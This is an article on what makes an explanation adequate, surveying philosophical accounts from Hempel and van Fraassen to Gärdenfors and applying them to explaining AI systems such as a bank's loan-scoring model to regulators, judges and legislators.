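# Explaining AI behaviour to non-experts: what makes an explanation adequate, and whether overseers can be given one

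## What does it mean to explain something to someone?

To explain something to someone is to give them information that helps them understand it, usually in answer to a "why" question. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s over what such an answer must contain, and psychologists have studied which answers people give and accept. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the question because they build systems that help decide who gets a loan or predict which patients are likely to recover, and they often cannot say why a system produced a given result. Some of the people who want such explanations can ban a system, fine its owner or rewrite the law that governs it, but few of them have studied machine learning, the technique of fitting a program to data instead of writing out its rules.

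*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Tim Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things. Miller complains that most work on explainable AI relied only on researchers' intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and that the people who understand the models best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay person.

### A refused loan

A woman applies for a loan at her bank. The bank uses a computer system that has learned from earlier borrowers' records how income, age and home address relate to repayment. The system rates her as high risk. A loan officer reads the score and turns her down, and she asks why.

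The bank's refusal is the *explanandum*, the fact or behaviour that someone wants explained. The officer who answers is the *explainer* and the woman is the *explainee*. Her question takes for granted that the bank did refuse. Miller, following the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, treats a why-question as "why" followed by a yes-or-no question whose answer the asker takes as settled. If the bank approved the loan and the letter went astray, there is no refusal to explain, and she needs a correction instead.

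Whether an explanation satisfies someone depends on the alternative they have in mind. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. If she asks why it refused her rather than lending, the answer is that her debts are large for her income. If she asks why it refused her rather than her brother, who earns and owes the same, the answer is that he has banked there for twenty years and she has for two. If she asks why it refused her this spring, when it approved an identical request last autumn, the answer is that in January it lowered the risk it would accept. All these answers can be true together, but each is useless to someone who was asking one of the other questions. Philosophers call the alternatives in the asker's mind the *contrast class*, and a single alternative a *foil*.

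Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* describes two explanations of a famine in India. A peasant cites the drought, which explains why the famine came that year rather than in another. An official of the World Health Organization cites the government's failure to store food, which explains why the famine came to India rather than to another country. Lipton's rule is roughly that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. If a bank refuses a woman a loan but not her brother, who owes as much as she does, her debts therefore cannot explain why it refused her and not him.

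In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis had proposed a looser rule, which is to cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice.

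The word "explain" also takes different kinds of subject. Potochnik's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spoonful of salt that will not dissolve in a beaker of water. We can say that the water's saturation explains this, that a solubility graph explains it, or that a chemist explains it to her audience. Similarly, the woman's debts explain the refusal, the bank's scoring formula explains it, and the officer explains it to her. A fact explains an event by being responsible for it, even if nobody ever finds out. A theory or model explains the event by representing what was responsible. Only a person explains it *to* someone, so only this kind of explaining can fail because of who is listening.

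Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, points out that these uses of "explain" cannot be combined in one sentence. "Jon and the flow of ions explain the nerve impulse" is odd because Jon lectures about nerve impulses and ions produce them. Craver also counts a fourth use, for the mental model in the head of someone who understands. Which use is basic remains in dispute. Craver puts the facts first and treats communication as "downstream" of them. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), writing about AI in medicine in *Explanatory pragmatism*, start from the person. They treat an explanation as an act in which an explainer conveys information so that an audience can gain some relevant understanding. Craver gives an *objective account* of explanation, in which the facts alone, usually causes or laws, determine what explains what. In a *pragmatic account*, such as Bas van Fraassen's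 or Peter Achinstein's, an explanation's success depends on the explainee's question, knowledge or purposes.

### Correct explanations and good ones

Both camps can accept that a correct explanation may still be a bad one. Craver imagines Jon telling a class that black holes inside the cell produce the nerve impulse. This is false, but the students understand it and repeat it in the exam. In a second case, Jon gives an accurate lecture that assumes knowledge the students lack, and they leave confused. In a third, the lecture is accurate and suits the students, but they are thinking about something else, so the failure is not Jon's.

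Lewis listed seven ways in which an act of explaining can disappoint, only one of which is falsehood. The loan officer might say something true that rules out almost nothing, such as "your application did not meet our criteria", or might give the right reason only by a lucky guess. The woman might already know the information, not care about that part of the story, or receive it in such a jumble that she cannot pick out what she needs. She might also arrive wrongly believing that the bank refused her because of her surname, and leave still believing it. Lewis did not think these faults were special to explanation, since they can also spoil information about Melbourne's trams. He saw merit in "addressing the right question", not in telling people what they hope to hear.

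In AI research, a *faithful* explanation correctly reports what produced the system's behaviour, rather than just telling a plausible story. An engineer could give the woman a perfectly faithful explanation, a printout of every calculation behind her score, and she would learn nothing she could use.

The modern debate about what makes an explanation correct begins with Carl Hempel, who held that an explanation shows that the event "was to be expected". On his model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes it, an explanation is an argument whose premises are true and include at least one law of nature that the argument needs. A description of the event follows logically from those premises. An explanation that cited a bank's strict limit on debt, and the woman's debts above it, would have the same form, although a lending rule is not a law of nature.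 If the law is only statistical, the premises must make the event highly probable. For example, most people with a streptococcus infection who take penicillin recover, and Jones took penicillin, so Jones's recovery was likely. But people can often predict something from facts that do not explain it. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. One can also safely predict that a man who takes birth control pills will not become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it.

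One obvious problem with such arguments is that they leave out causes. For Lewis, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causal history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody can recite all of it, so an explainer has to select, and many causal theorists would select the factors that made a difference. The man would not have become pregnant even without the pills, so the pills are not part of the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes James Woodward's version, on which an explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" by showing how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the cause and altered nothing else. If someone can say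 whether the bank would have lent to the woman had she owed a third less, they know more than that the refusal was predictable.

### What there is to explain about an AI system

A request to "explain the AI" does not specify what needs explaining. Nyrup and Robinson found that writers on the subject ask for explanations of whole models, their components, individual decisions, several models working together, and the design process. Most of what people ask about a single system concerns one of four things.

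| What someone wants explained | The question, for the bank's system | What an answer cites |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Why did this applicant get a high risk score? | The details of her application that made the difference |
| A pattern of behaviour | Why do applicants from one district get higher scores than applicants from another? | What those applications have in common, and how scores vary with it |
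| The internal mechanism | What happens between the application going in and the score coming out? | Parts of the system and what each contributes |
| The training that produced it | How did the system come to score people this way? | The data, the learning procedure and the developer's choices |

Biologists have long drawn similar distinctions. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen separated four questions about why an animal does something: what the behaviour is for, how it evolved, what mechanism in the animal causes it, and how it develops during the animal's life. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies them to machines, replacing development with training and evolution with the incentives that shaped today's dominant models. One can also ask what a machine is for. The answer "to cut losses on bad loans" may satisfy a legislator who wonders why banks buy such systems,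 but it does not explain to the woman why her application failed.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real pattern of this kind. After the company launched GPT-5.1, one of the language models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Single answers revealed little, since one goblin in a metaphor is harmless. It was more useful to look at how the word was distributed across answers. The "Nerdy" personality, a setting users could choose, accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin".

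OpenAI then examined training, in which the model is rewarded more for some outputs than for others. The company compared outputs with and without creature words for the same tasks. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward designed to encourage the nerdy style was higher for outputs with creature words. The evidence suggested that the habit had then spread to answers without the nerdy setting, and OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own outputs in later training can reinforce this spread. A further search found other creature words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon".

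This explains a pattern by the training that produced it. It doesn't identify which part of the network produces the word, and OpenAI could remove the reward and filter the training data without knowing which part that was. Research that explains a network's behaviour by identifying the parts that cause it is called *mechanistic interpretability*. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the study of behaviour as a complementary route to understanding.

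OpenAI had to investigate its own product because nobody writes the rules of a trained network. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and can point to the line that turned the woman down. A network's developers choose its general layout, the data and a learning procedure. The procedure compares the network's guesses on the examples with the right answers, then shifts a large set of numbers slightly to bring the next guesses closer. After enough rounds, the network gives good answers. Zednik (2019) stresses in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that the developers do not choose those numbers, and so do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem.

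The developers can usually look up every number in the network, but this doesn't readily explain its decisions, because the numbers are unlabelled and the effect of changing one depends on many others. Whatever the network has learned about unreliable borrowers may not correspond to any single number.

Zednik adds that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, who lacks knowledge of the elements that would explain its behaviour. Those elements vary from person to person. An engineer who wants to repair the bank's system may need its internal variables, while the teller who types in applications needs to know what the fields mean and which output to pass on. Making the system transparent to the engineer therefore doesn't make it transparent to the teller or to anyone in government.

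### Who the overseers are

Zednik, following Tomsett and colleagues, lists the people involved with a system like the bank's. Creators build and maintain it. Operators, such as tellers, enter the data and receive the scores, and executors in the back office act on those scores. The applicant is the decision-subject. Examiners audit the system or investigate it after something goes wrong, and Zednik expected new data-protection law to give them more work.

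An *overseer*, as the word is used here, is someone with authority over an AI system or its developer who need not be a technical expert. The teller uses the system and the applicant lives with the result, but neither can order the bank to switch it off. Overseers can, or can make rules for those who do, and what they need explained follows from what they have to decide:

- A regulator decides whether the bank may go on using the system and whether it should pay a penalty. One applicant's score settles little here. The regulator needs the pattern, for instance whether people with the same finances fare worse in one district than in another.
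- A judge decides whether this bank broke the law in this case and what it owes. That may turn on a single output, on the pattern behind it, or on what the developer knew during training.
- Legislators decide what all banks must do, including banks whose systems nobody has built yet. They have more use for a general grasp of how training shapes behaviour than for the details of any one product.
- A board member decides whether the company should deploy the system and how much risk to accept, often on the advice of managers who want to go ahead.

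The law sometimes obliges companies to explain themselves to these people, but a legal duty does not supply the background that an explainee lacks.

Within one agency, authority and expertise can also belong to different people. A financial regulator may employ statisticians and engineers who can analyse the bank's system in detail, while the commissioner who signs the order trained as a lawyer. The bank's engineers must then explain the system to the regulator's experts, who share most of their vocabulary, and those experts must explain it to the commissioner, who does not. A judge who hears expert witnesses and a legislator with technical staff are in much the same position as the commissioner.

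## Does a good explanation depend on who is listening?

An engineer at the bank, a statistician at the regulator and the commissioner who signs the order may all ask why the system gave one applicant a high score, but a single answer will rarely serve all three. Philosophers on both sides of the debate accept this but disagree about what it implies. One side holds that there is one explanation for everybody, and that explainers merely adapt it to each listener. The other holds that nothing counts as the explanation of an event until somebody asks a particular question about it, taking particular things for granted.

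Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) is the best-known defence of the second view. It uses N. R. Hanson's example of a road death, which a doctor attributes to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to defective brakes, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen objects to adding these up into one complete explanation, because each speaker holds fixed what another varies. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and claims that the accident need not have happened if the view had been clear, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and claims the same for better brakes. Which fact stands out as "the cause" depends on the speaker's interests and on how they came to the problem.

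### A question with three parts

Van Fraassen holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. It consists of ordinary descriptive information, which becomes an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a woman is a daughter only in relation to her parents. A theory of explanation therefore has to start with how why-questions differ from one another.

He identifies a why-question by three things. Its *topic* is the fact to be explained. Its *contrast class* is the topic together with its alternatives. Its *relevance relation* specifies the kind of reason the asker wants. For example, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. He probably wants an answer like "because we are expecting company", and the son would be impudent to reply that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. But if the two of them are rewiring the house and the father fears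 he has caused a short circuit, that reply is helpful. The question's wording and the contrast between on and off are the same in both cases, but the father wants a different kind of reason.

In van Fraassen's theory, the question is a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it asserts that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that A is true. The word "because" adds only that A stands in the relation R to P and X, which makes A the kind of reason the asker requested. Using the word doesn't commit the speaker to any claim about causes or necessity in nature.

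A why-question therefore presupposes that its topic is true, that everything else in its contrast class is false, and that at least one truth is relevant in the requested way. People judge whether these conditions hold by using their shared background assumptions, which van Fraassen calls K and which include the scientific theories they accept. The question *arises* for them if K implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and does not rule out every relevant answer. If the question does not arise, they should correct the asker instead of answering.

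This view handles a case that was a problem for Hempel's model, which required an explanation to make the outcome likely. Only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis, and few of them do. If a mother asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis when his brothers do not, the doctor can answer that he had untreated syphilis, even though this did not make paresis likely. But suppose everyone in the mayor's country club has had untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he fell ill when the other members did not. Doctors cannot answer that question and should reject it.

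Once a question arises, people can rank the answers to it, and van Fraassen proposes three tests. One is how probable A is, given K. Another is how far A favours the topic over the alternatives. For this test the judge cannot use the whole of K, because K already includes the topic, which would be certain whatever A was. The judge has to set some knowledge aside and ask how A shifts the probabilities given the rest. (Peter Gärdenfors built his own account on a similar idea, the explainee's expectations before learning the fact.)

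An answer can pass this test even if it makes the topic less probable. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand possible outcomes, of which ten start with a probability of 0.099 each and the others with almost none. One of the ten is the outcome that actually happened. After the answer, it has a probability of 0.090 and every other outcome about 0.001. It is slightly less likely than before, but it is now far more likely than any other outcome, including the nine that were equally likely at first.

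The last test is whether another possible answer is more probable than A, favours the topic more, or makes A irrelevant. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of female applicants than of male ones, and it has rejected Janet. "Because she is a woman" seems to favour rejection. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women apply more often to the departments that reject most people. Once we know that Janet applied in history, knowing her sex doesn't change our estimate of her chances, so "because she applied in history" is the better answer.

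Van Fraassen had less confidence in these tests than in the rest of the theory. He offered no formula for measuring how far an answer favours the topic or for weighing that against the answer's own probability. He let context determine which knowledge the judge should set aside, and remarked that rival theories had the same gap.

### The tower and the shadow

On Hempel's model, a flagpole's shadow explains the pole's height as well as the height explains the shadow. Many philosophers say the two differ because the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. Van Fraassen attributes the difference to the relevance relation, which is the kind of reason being asked for. People who ask about a pole's height usually want to know how it came to be that high, and its shadow played no part in that. If he is right, the shadow should sometimes explain the height in a different context, and he wrote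 a short story to show this.

The narrator is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, as the shadow of a tower moves towards them. He asks why the shadow must be so long. The Chevalier replies that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He says he made it 175 feet high because the Queen would have been 175 that year, and the height, the sun's course and the laws of light determine the length of the shadow. That night a housemaid tells the narrator instead that the tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved to the point of madness. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so in her version the shadow explains the tower's height.

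Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, replies that the builder's plan explains the height. A full answer would derive the height from what the Chevalier intended, the success of his plan and the stability of the building. The shadow's length matters only because he had it in mind, and mentioning it is a way of telling us about his intentions. Hempel's problem was why merely calculating the height from the shadow and the angle of the sun doesn't explain it. The story doesn't make that calculation any more explanatory.

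Kitcher's point is plainer if the builders misjudged the angle and the real shadow stops a yard short of the terrace. The vow still explains the tower's height, but the actual shadow does not. Renato Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, defends van Fraassen but concedes that van Fraassen reinterpreted the problem instead of solving it in Hempel's form. Cani also grants that both the Chevalier's answer and the maid's rely on causal relevance. So the story, like the porch light, is good evidence that an asker may want to hear about intentions rather than optics, but poor evidence that the asker's interests can reverse which of two facts explains the other.

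### Explaining as something people do

Peter Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), starts from the act of explaining. If a loan officer tells a customer "you owe a great deal of money", those words could be an explanation, a reproach or a warning. The difference lies in what the officer is trying to do. On Achinstein's definition, someone explains a matter by saying something if they meet these conditions:

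- They intend their words to make the matter understandable.
- They believe that the words express a correct answer to the question.
- They intend the words to bring about understanding by getting the explainee to know that this is a correct answer.

The last condition excludes cases where the officer's words lead to understanding only indirectly. If the officer says something so irritating that the customer goes home, studies her finances and works out the reason for the refusal herself, the officer has not explained it.

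Someone can meet all these conditions and still be wrong, since the officer only has to believe the answer. Achinstein judges correctness separately, by whether the proposition an explanation offers is a correct answer to the question, regardless of the audience. Whether the explanation is *good* depends heavily on the audience, because a good explanation can make the matter understandable to them in a way that suits them. An explainer follows what Achinstein calls instructions, or rules about what sort of answer to give, such as "use no chemistry" or "describe the mechanism in detail". Instructions suit an audience who do not already understand the matter in the way the instructions require, could come to do so from an answer that follows them, are interested in doing so, and would gain something valuable from it.

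Suppose someone asks why a bridge collapsed and is told that the initial conditions of the universe and the laws of nature caused it. If the universe is deterministic, this explanation is correct, as it would be for every other event in history, but it is almost never a good one. It would not help an engineer, a bereaved family or a judge. It might interest someone who wondered whether the collapse happened by pure chance, but few people who ask about bridges want to know that.

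In *Explanation*, Matti Sintonen describes a less extreme failure. Someone asks who authorised an arms deal and is told that it was the head of the National Security Council. The answer may be right, but it does not settle the question for a person who doesn't know who that is or what the council is. Sintonen analyses explaining as a relation between an explainer, an explainee, a fact, an utterance and the problem that gave rise to the question. The utterance has to be the right type of answer, tell the explainee something new, keep to the point and change what the explainee knows. It must also be factually relevant, meaning that the fact holds *because* the answer does.

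Factual relevance is the only requirement that does not depend on the explainee. Sintonen finds signs of the other requirements even in theories that were meant to exclude audiences. Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, for example, ruled out arguments in which the particular facts cited already entail the event, such as those that cite the event as its own explanation. They stated this as a rule of logic, but Sintonen thinks the underlying fault is that such an answer tells the asker nothing new.

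### The case for leaving the listener out

Philosophers who favour an objective account can accept most of what Achinstein and Sintonen say about *good* explanations. They can point out that Achinstein's theory depends on the notion of a correct answer, and that the listener doesn't determine which answers are correct. If so, the philosopher's main job is to find out what makes an answer correct, and the study of audiences belongs to psychology or teaching.

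Wesley Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, states this view in its causal form. For Salmon, to explain an event is to show how it fits into the world's regular patterns, usually by revealing the mechanism that produced it. He supports this with events that nobody could have expected, such as the decay of an atom that was very unlikely to decay in that minute. Physics can give the law of chance that governed the decay, but that law gives no reason to expect it. Peter Railton saw that Hempel had tied together two ideas, that an event falls under a law and that someone could have expected it. When these conflict, Railton and Salmon keep the first and drop the second, so their account of explanation no longer refers to anyone's expectations.

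Salmon also thought that air crashes and other disasters were among the most persuasive examples for a causal theory. If metal fatigue brought down an aircraft, it did so before anyone asked why. If the investigators had blamed the pilot, their explanation would have been as wrong as Jon's black holes, however many readers it convinced. People have been content with bad explanations, sometimes for centuries, and an objective account makes it easy to say what those explanations lacked.

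Michael Strevens compares the conventions by which people communicate explanations to the atmosphere's distortion of starlight. An astronomer needs to understand the distortion only in order to see the star accurately. Similarly, a philosopher who studies everyday explanations needs to know, for instance, that people leave out what their listeners already know. Otherwise the philosopher might conclude that the omitted facts explain nothing. The comparison suits that purpose, but it is less help to the loan officer, who already knows why the system refused the woman and must now decide what to tell her.

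Railton proposed that behind all such conventions there is an "ideal explanatory text", a complete account of how an event came about and of the laws that governed it. Nobody ever gives this text in full, but an ordinary reply is explanatory to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about what the text contains. Salmon adopted the idea, and thought that the text would include everything relevant, while the asker's interests would determine which part to mention.

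Van Fraassen had an argument against a proposal of this kind. He imagines an omniscient being with no particular interests, legal, mechanical or other. No why-question would occur to it, so it would have all the information but no explanations. If it had interests, its questions would depend on context as ours do, and its only advantage would be that it could answer all of them. Salmon could agree with nearly all of this and still call the information the explanation. To that extent, he and van Fraassen use the word "explain" differently.

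They do disagree, though, about the relevance relation. Objective accounts can easily accept contrast classes, because the planner and the carriage-builder have different questions in mind about the crash and the facts settle the answer to each. Lipton's rule already combines contrasts with causes. It is a much stronger claim that context also determines which *kind* of connection makes an answer explanatory. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) calls these two claims the "Contrastivity Thesis" and the "Relevance Thesis", and criticises the view that combines them. The best-known attack on van Fraassen targets the relevance relation.

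### Can any truth explain any other?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argue that his theory leads to an "anything goes" view of explanation. The formal definition puts no limit on what R may be, and in logic a relation is just a set of pairs, so anyone can make one up. Kitcher gives a recipe. Take any two truths, A and B. Let A be "copper conducts electricity" and B "the bank refused the loan". Then build a question as follows:

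1. The topic is B.
2. The contrast class is X = {B, not-B}, so the question is why the bank refused rather than not refusing.
3. The relevance relation is R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}. It holds between A and this topic with this contrast class, and between nothing else whatsoever.

Anyone who knows that the bank refused the loan, and has no reason to think every relevant claim is false, must accept that this question arises. Its only direct answer is that the bank refused the loan because copper conducts electricity.

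The tests for ranking answers do not prevent this. The conductivity of copper alone does not favour refusal over approval, but a slightly longer A does. Let A be "copper conducts electricity, and either copper does not conduct electricity or the bank refused the loan". This is true and logically implies that the bank refused, so it gets the highest possible marks for favouring the topic. It also has no competitors, because R does not admit any other answer.

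Kitcher and Salmon also use a relevance relation that people have actually believed in, the influence of the stars. With that relation, they ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day of that year. An astrologer can truly describe the positions of the stars and planets, and astrological theory may imply that a man with Kennedy's horoscope would die on that date. Kitcher and Salmon hold that anyone who accepts twentieth-century science should reject the question, because the stars have no such influence, but they argue that nothing in van Fraassen's theory entitles him to reject it.

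Van Fraassen could add a restriction on R, but they think this would conflict with his wider philosophy. He is an empiricist, and he holds that accepting a scientific theory means believing only that it fits everything we can observe. In his view, a theory's power to explain is a reason to use it but not further evidence that it is true. If some relations are explanatory whatever anyone's interests, then theories that capture them have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations, and he denies that any such merit exists.

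### What the replies give away

Following Alan Richardson, Elisabeth Lloyd and Carl Anderson reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993) that van Fraassen's book contained the restriction from the start. Van Fraassen had written that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context then selects among the scientifically relevant factors. Astrology is not accepted science, so he too would reject the Kennedy question. Cani extends the reply to Kitcher's recipe, arguing that no accepted theory contains a relation that holds only between copper and one woman's loan.

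Lloyd and Anderson show how the restriction works with an example about smoking. One person in a group has developed lung cancer, and Bill asks for an explanation in terms of the members' smoking histories. Jane accepts the medical theory that smoking matters, and answers that the patient smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick believes that smoking has nothing to do with the cancer. If he got this belief from a tarot reader, he has no grounds for rejecting the question and can only say that he doesn't know the answer. If he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, he may reject it. So relevance depends on what someone has scientific reason to accept, which is a stricter standard than what they believe or care about.

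The contrast class needs a limit. Kareem Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, notes that if a contrast only had to pair a truth with a falsehood, we could ask why two and two make four rather than London being in Asia. He argues that an alternative is suitable only if some member of the research community could reasonably have expected it. For example, Copernicus's critics thought that if the earth moved, the stars should appear to shift, so he had to explain why they looked fixed. He replied that the stars were much further away than people supposed.

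These replies rebut the charge that anything can count as an explanation. Whether they also concede the main point depends on how we read the parenthesis in a passage that Lloyd and Anderson cite, where van Fraassen speaks of factors "which are (or which the scientific theory lists as) objectively relevant". If the factors have to *be* relevant, then the facts determine what can explain an event, and context only chooses among the candidates, as Salmon believed. If an accepted theory only has to *list* them as relevant, van Fraassen's account stays pragmatic, but the stars can again explain events wherever people accept astrology. Cani sees no difficulty in this.

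On van Fraassen's account, "because" marks only the kind of reason requested, so a court astrologer who explains a king's death by accurately reporting the positions of the planets has said nothing false. Van Fraassen can fault the astrologer's theory, whose predictions fail, but he cannot say that the answer is wrong about what the death depended on. He accepts that false theories can explain, citing Newton's explanation of the tides. That example is easier to accept because the moon does raise the tides, even though Newton's theory turned out to be incorrect.

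A pragmatic account can avoid this trouble by building more into the meaning of "because". In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) criticize earlier pragmatic proposals, including van Fraassen's and Achinstein's, as "programmatic and informal". Their formal theory derives many features of explanation from how conversation works, but it also assumes that "because" communicates dependence, typically causal. On that assumption, the astrologer's answer is false, since the death did not depend on the planets.

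The right restriction, though, is hard to state once and for all. Requiring accepted science does not settle the flagpole case, because optics relates height and shadow by a single equation that can be solved in either direction, and it does not mark one direction as the explanatory one. Requiring causes would settle the case but might exclude good physics. Van Fraassen points out that scientists calculated the number of molecules in a standard quantity of gas from the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid, and got the same number from experiments with electric current. Neither experiment caused the other's result. The results agree because matter has the same atomic structure in both. Kitcher left open whether one set of relevance relations would work for all sciences and periods.

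The restriction therefore preserves van Fraassen's theory as an account of questions and answers, but it means that context alone cannot determine which relevance relations count. He leaves that to science. Kitcher accepts the theory on roughly these terms. He calls it "no small contribution" and suggests that whoever works out which relevance relations are genuine could add the result to van Fraassen's framework.

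Lloyd and Anderson maintain that the remaining disagreement makes no practical difference. Nobody can consult the ideal explanatory text directly, so Salmon and van Fraassen would both use the best current science to decide which questions to accept and how to judge the answers, and they would reach the same verdicts. Salmon can add that some of those verdicts are correct in a deeper sense, but he will not explain anything differently. Achinstein's work suggests that a pragmatist may even agree with him. Cani recounts Achinstein's example of Ernest Rutherford, who explained how atoms scatter certain particles by proposing that the atom has a nucleus. The explanation succeeded partly because physicists already believed that the answer must lie in the structure of matter. One can accept this and still hold that atoms have nuclei whatever physicists believe.

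Lloyd and Anderson are persuasive about a single community at a single time. The difference matters more when the explainer and the listener know different things, or when the explainer's theory is wrong. The bank's engineers might have good reasons to believe a mistaken theory of how their system scores people. What they tell the woman would then be a proper explanation by the standards they accept, but it would still be unfaithful to the system, and if she paid off a debt that the system had ignored, she would waste her money.

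Salmon and van Fraassen could still give the loan officer much the same advice. If the woman's surname played no part in the refusal, the officer should not cite it, even if the woman would readily believe that it did. Many factors contributed to the refusal, including her debts, her short history with the bank and the stricter limit it set in January. The officer should choose which of these to mention based on what the woman is asking and what she already knows.

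## Is explaining a matter of correcting what the listener expected?

People seldom ask why something happened if they expected it. They ask when an event conflicts with their other beliefs, and a good answer removes the conflict. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors (1980), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations*, turned this idea into a definition. He argued that whether some sentences explain an event depends on whether they would have made it more believable to a particular person, given that person's state of knowledge.

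### Beliefs before the surprise

A woman who asks why the bank refused her a loan already knows that it did. She gives the refusal a probability of 1, and no answer can raise that. Gärdenfors therefore works with the beliefs she would have without the refusal. He removes her belief in the event, keeps as many of her other beliefs as possible, and calls this step *contraction*. Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, set out a later version of his definition. Let E be the event, X the proposed explanation, P the person's present probabilities and P⁻ her probabilities after contraction. Then X explains E to her if two conditions hold:

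- P⁻(E | X) > P⁻(E). Without the knowledge that E happened, learning X would have made E more probable.
- P(X) < 1. She does not already know X.

In Gärdenfors's example, Victoria turns up tanned in February, a friend asks why, and she says she has been on holiday in the Canary Islands. Suppose that before he saw her, the friend thought there was a 5 per cent chance that she had been there, a 90 per cent chance of sunshine if she had, and a 2 per cent chance that she had used a tanning salon. He thinks that either the sun or the salon would certainly tan her and that nothing else would.

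Before he hears about the trip, he should expect her to be tanned only if she caught the sun on the islands (4.5 per cent) or used a salon (2 per cent), so the probability of a tan is 1 − (0.955 × 0.98), or about 6 per cent. Once he hears about it, he should expect her to be pale only if it rained and she avoided the salon, so the probability rises to 1 − (0.10 × 0.98), or about 90 per cent. Her answer explains the tan to him, but it would be useless to some of her other friends.

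| What the friend knew beforehand | Chance of a tan without her answer | Chance of a tan given her answer | Does the trip explain the tan to him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a trip | 6% | 90% | Yes |
| That she had gone to the islands | 90% | 90% | No, he knew it already |
| That it rained there all week | 2% | 2% | No, the trip makes no difference |

A friend who knew about the trip would not normally ask. If he does, he is probably missing some other fact. Perhaps he thinks the islands are overcast in February and gives sunshine only a 10 per cent chance, so he puts the chance of a tan at about 12 per cent. For him the explanation is that it was sunny all week.

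The missing information can also be a general fact. In another of Gärdenfors's examples, Mr Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who knows that he worked in asbestos manufacturing, but knows nothing about asbestos, needs to hear how often it causes the disease, while someone who knows about asbestos but not about Mr Johansson needs to hear about his job. Similarly, a bank's engineers can tell a regulator's statistician only that the system learned from records of a recession, but the commissioner may also need to hear that such systems repeat the patterns in the records they learn from.

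Gärdenfors measured an explanation's power by how much it raises the probability of what it explains, which is 84 percentage points for the suntan. Chajewska and Halpern prefer to divide the new probability by the old one. They point out that a rise from 0.500001 to 0.51 is the same size as a rise from 0.000001 to 0.01, though the second would impress people far more. Both measures ignore how likely the explanation itself is. If Victoria had said she spent January crossing the Sahara on foot, that would make her tan at least as probable as a week in the Canaries would, but her friend would have good reason to doubt her.

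Contraction is the least settled part of the theory. When the friend sets aside his belief that Victoria is tanned, should he also set aside his belief that she looks well, which he formed because of the tan? The rules for contraction often allow several answers. Van Fraassen faced the same difficulty in saying which knowledge a judge should ignore, and he left it to context. Gärdenfors (1990), in *An epistemic analysis of explanations and causal beliefs*, hoped to reduce the problems of explanation and causality to finding the right contraction. He suggested, for example, that contraction should not change the probabilities of anything that happened before the supposed cause.

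### Less surprise without an explanation

Wesley Salmon's counterexample to Hempel, a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant, is also a problem for Gärdenfors. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* spells out that the listener must know that the pills prevent pregnancy but not know whether men can become pregnant. A visitor from another planet, for example, might give John a 70 per cent chance of getting through the year without a pregnancy, but 99 per cent if she knew that he takes the pill. When she learns about the pills, her surprise falls and both of Gärdenfors's conditions hold, even though the pills are not the reason John didn't become pregnant.

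The same problem arises in more ordinary cases. A falling barometer makes rain more probable without causing it, and a symptom makes a disease more probable. Gärdenfors was willing to say that a symptom explains a disease, though not causally. Chajewska and Halpern reply that a friend who asked why a patient had the disease would never accept the symptom as an answer. The friend would accept it if he had asked why the doctor *believed* that the patient had the disease. It is easy to confuse an explanation of a fact with an explanation of why someone believes it. If a regulator asks why a bank's system penalises one district, and an auditor shows her the statistics that revealed the penalty, she learns only why the auditor believes there is a penalty.

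The definition also allows an explanation to include irrelevant facts. Under this definition, "The bank refused her and a coin in Lima landed heads" has the greatest possible explanatory power, because it makes the refusal certain and the woman did not know about the coin.

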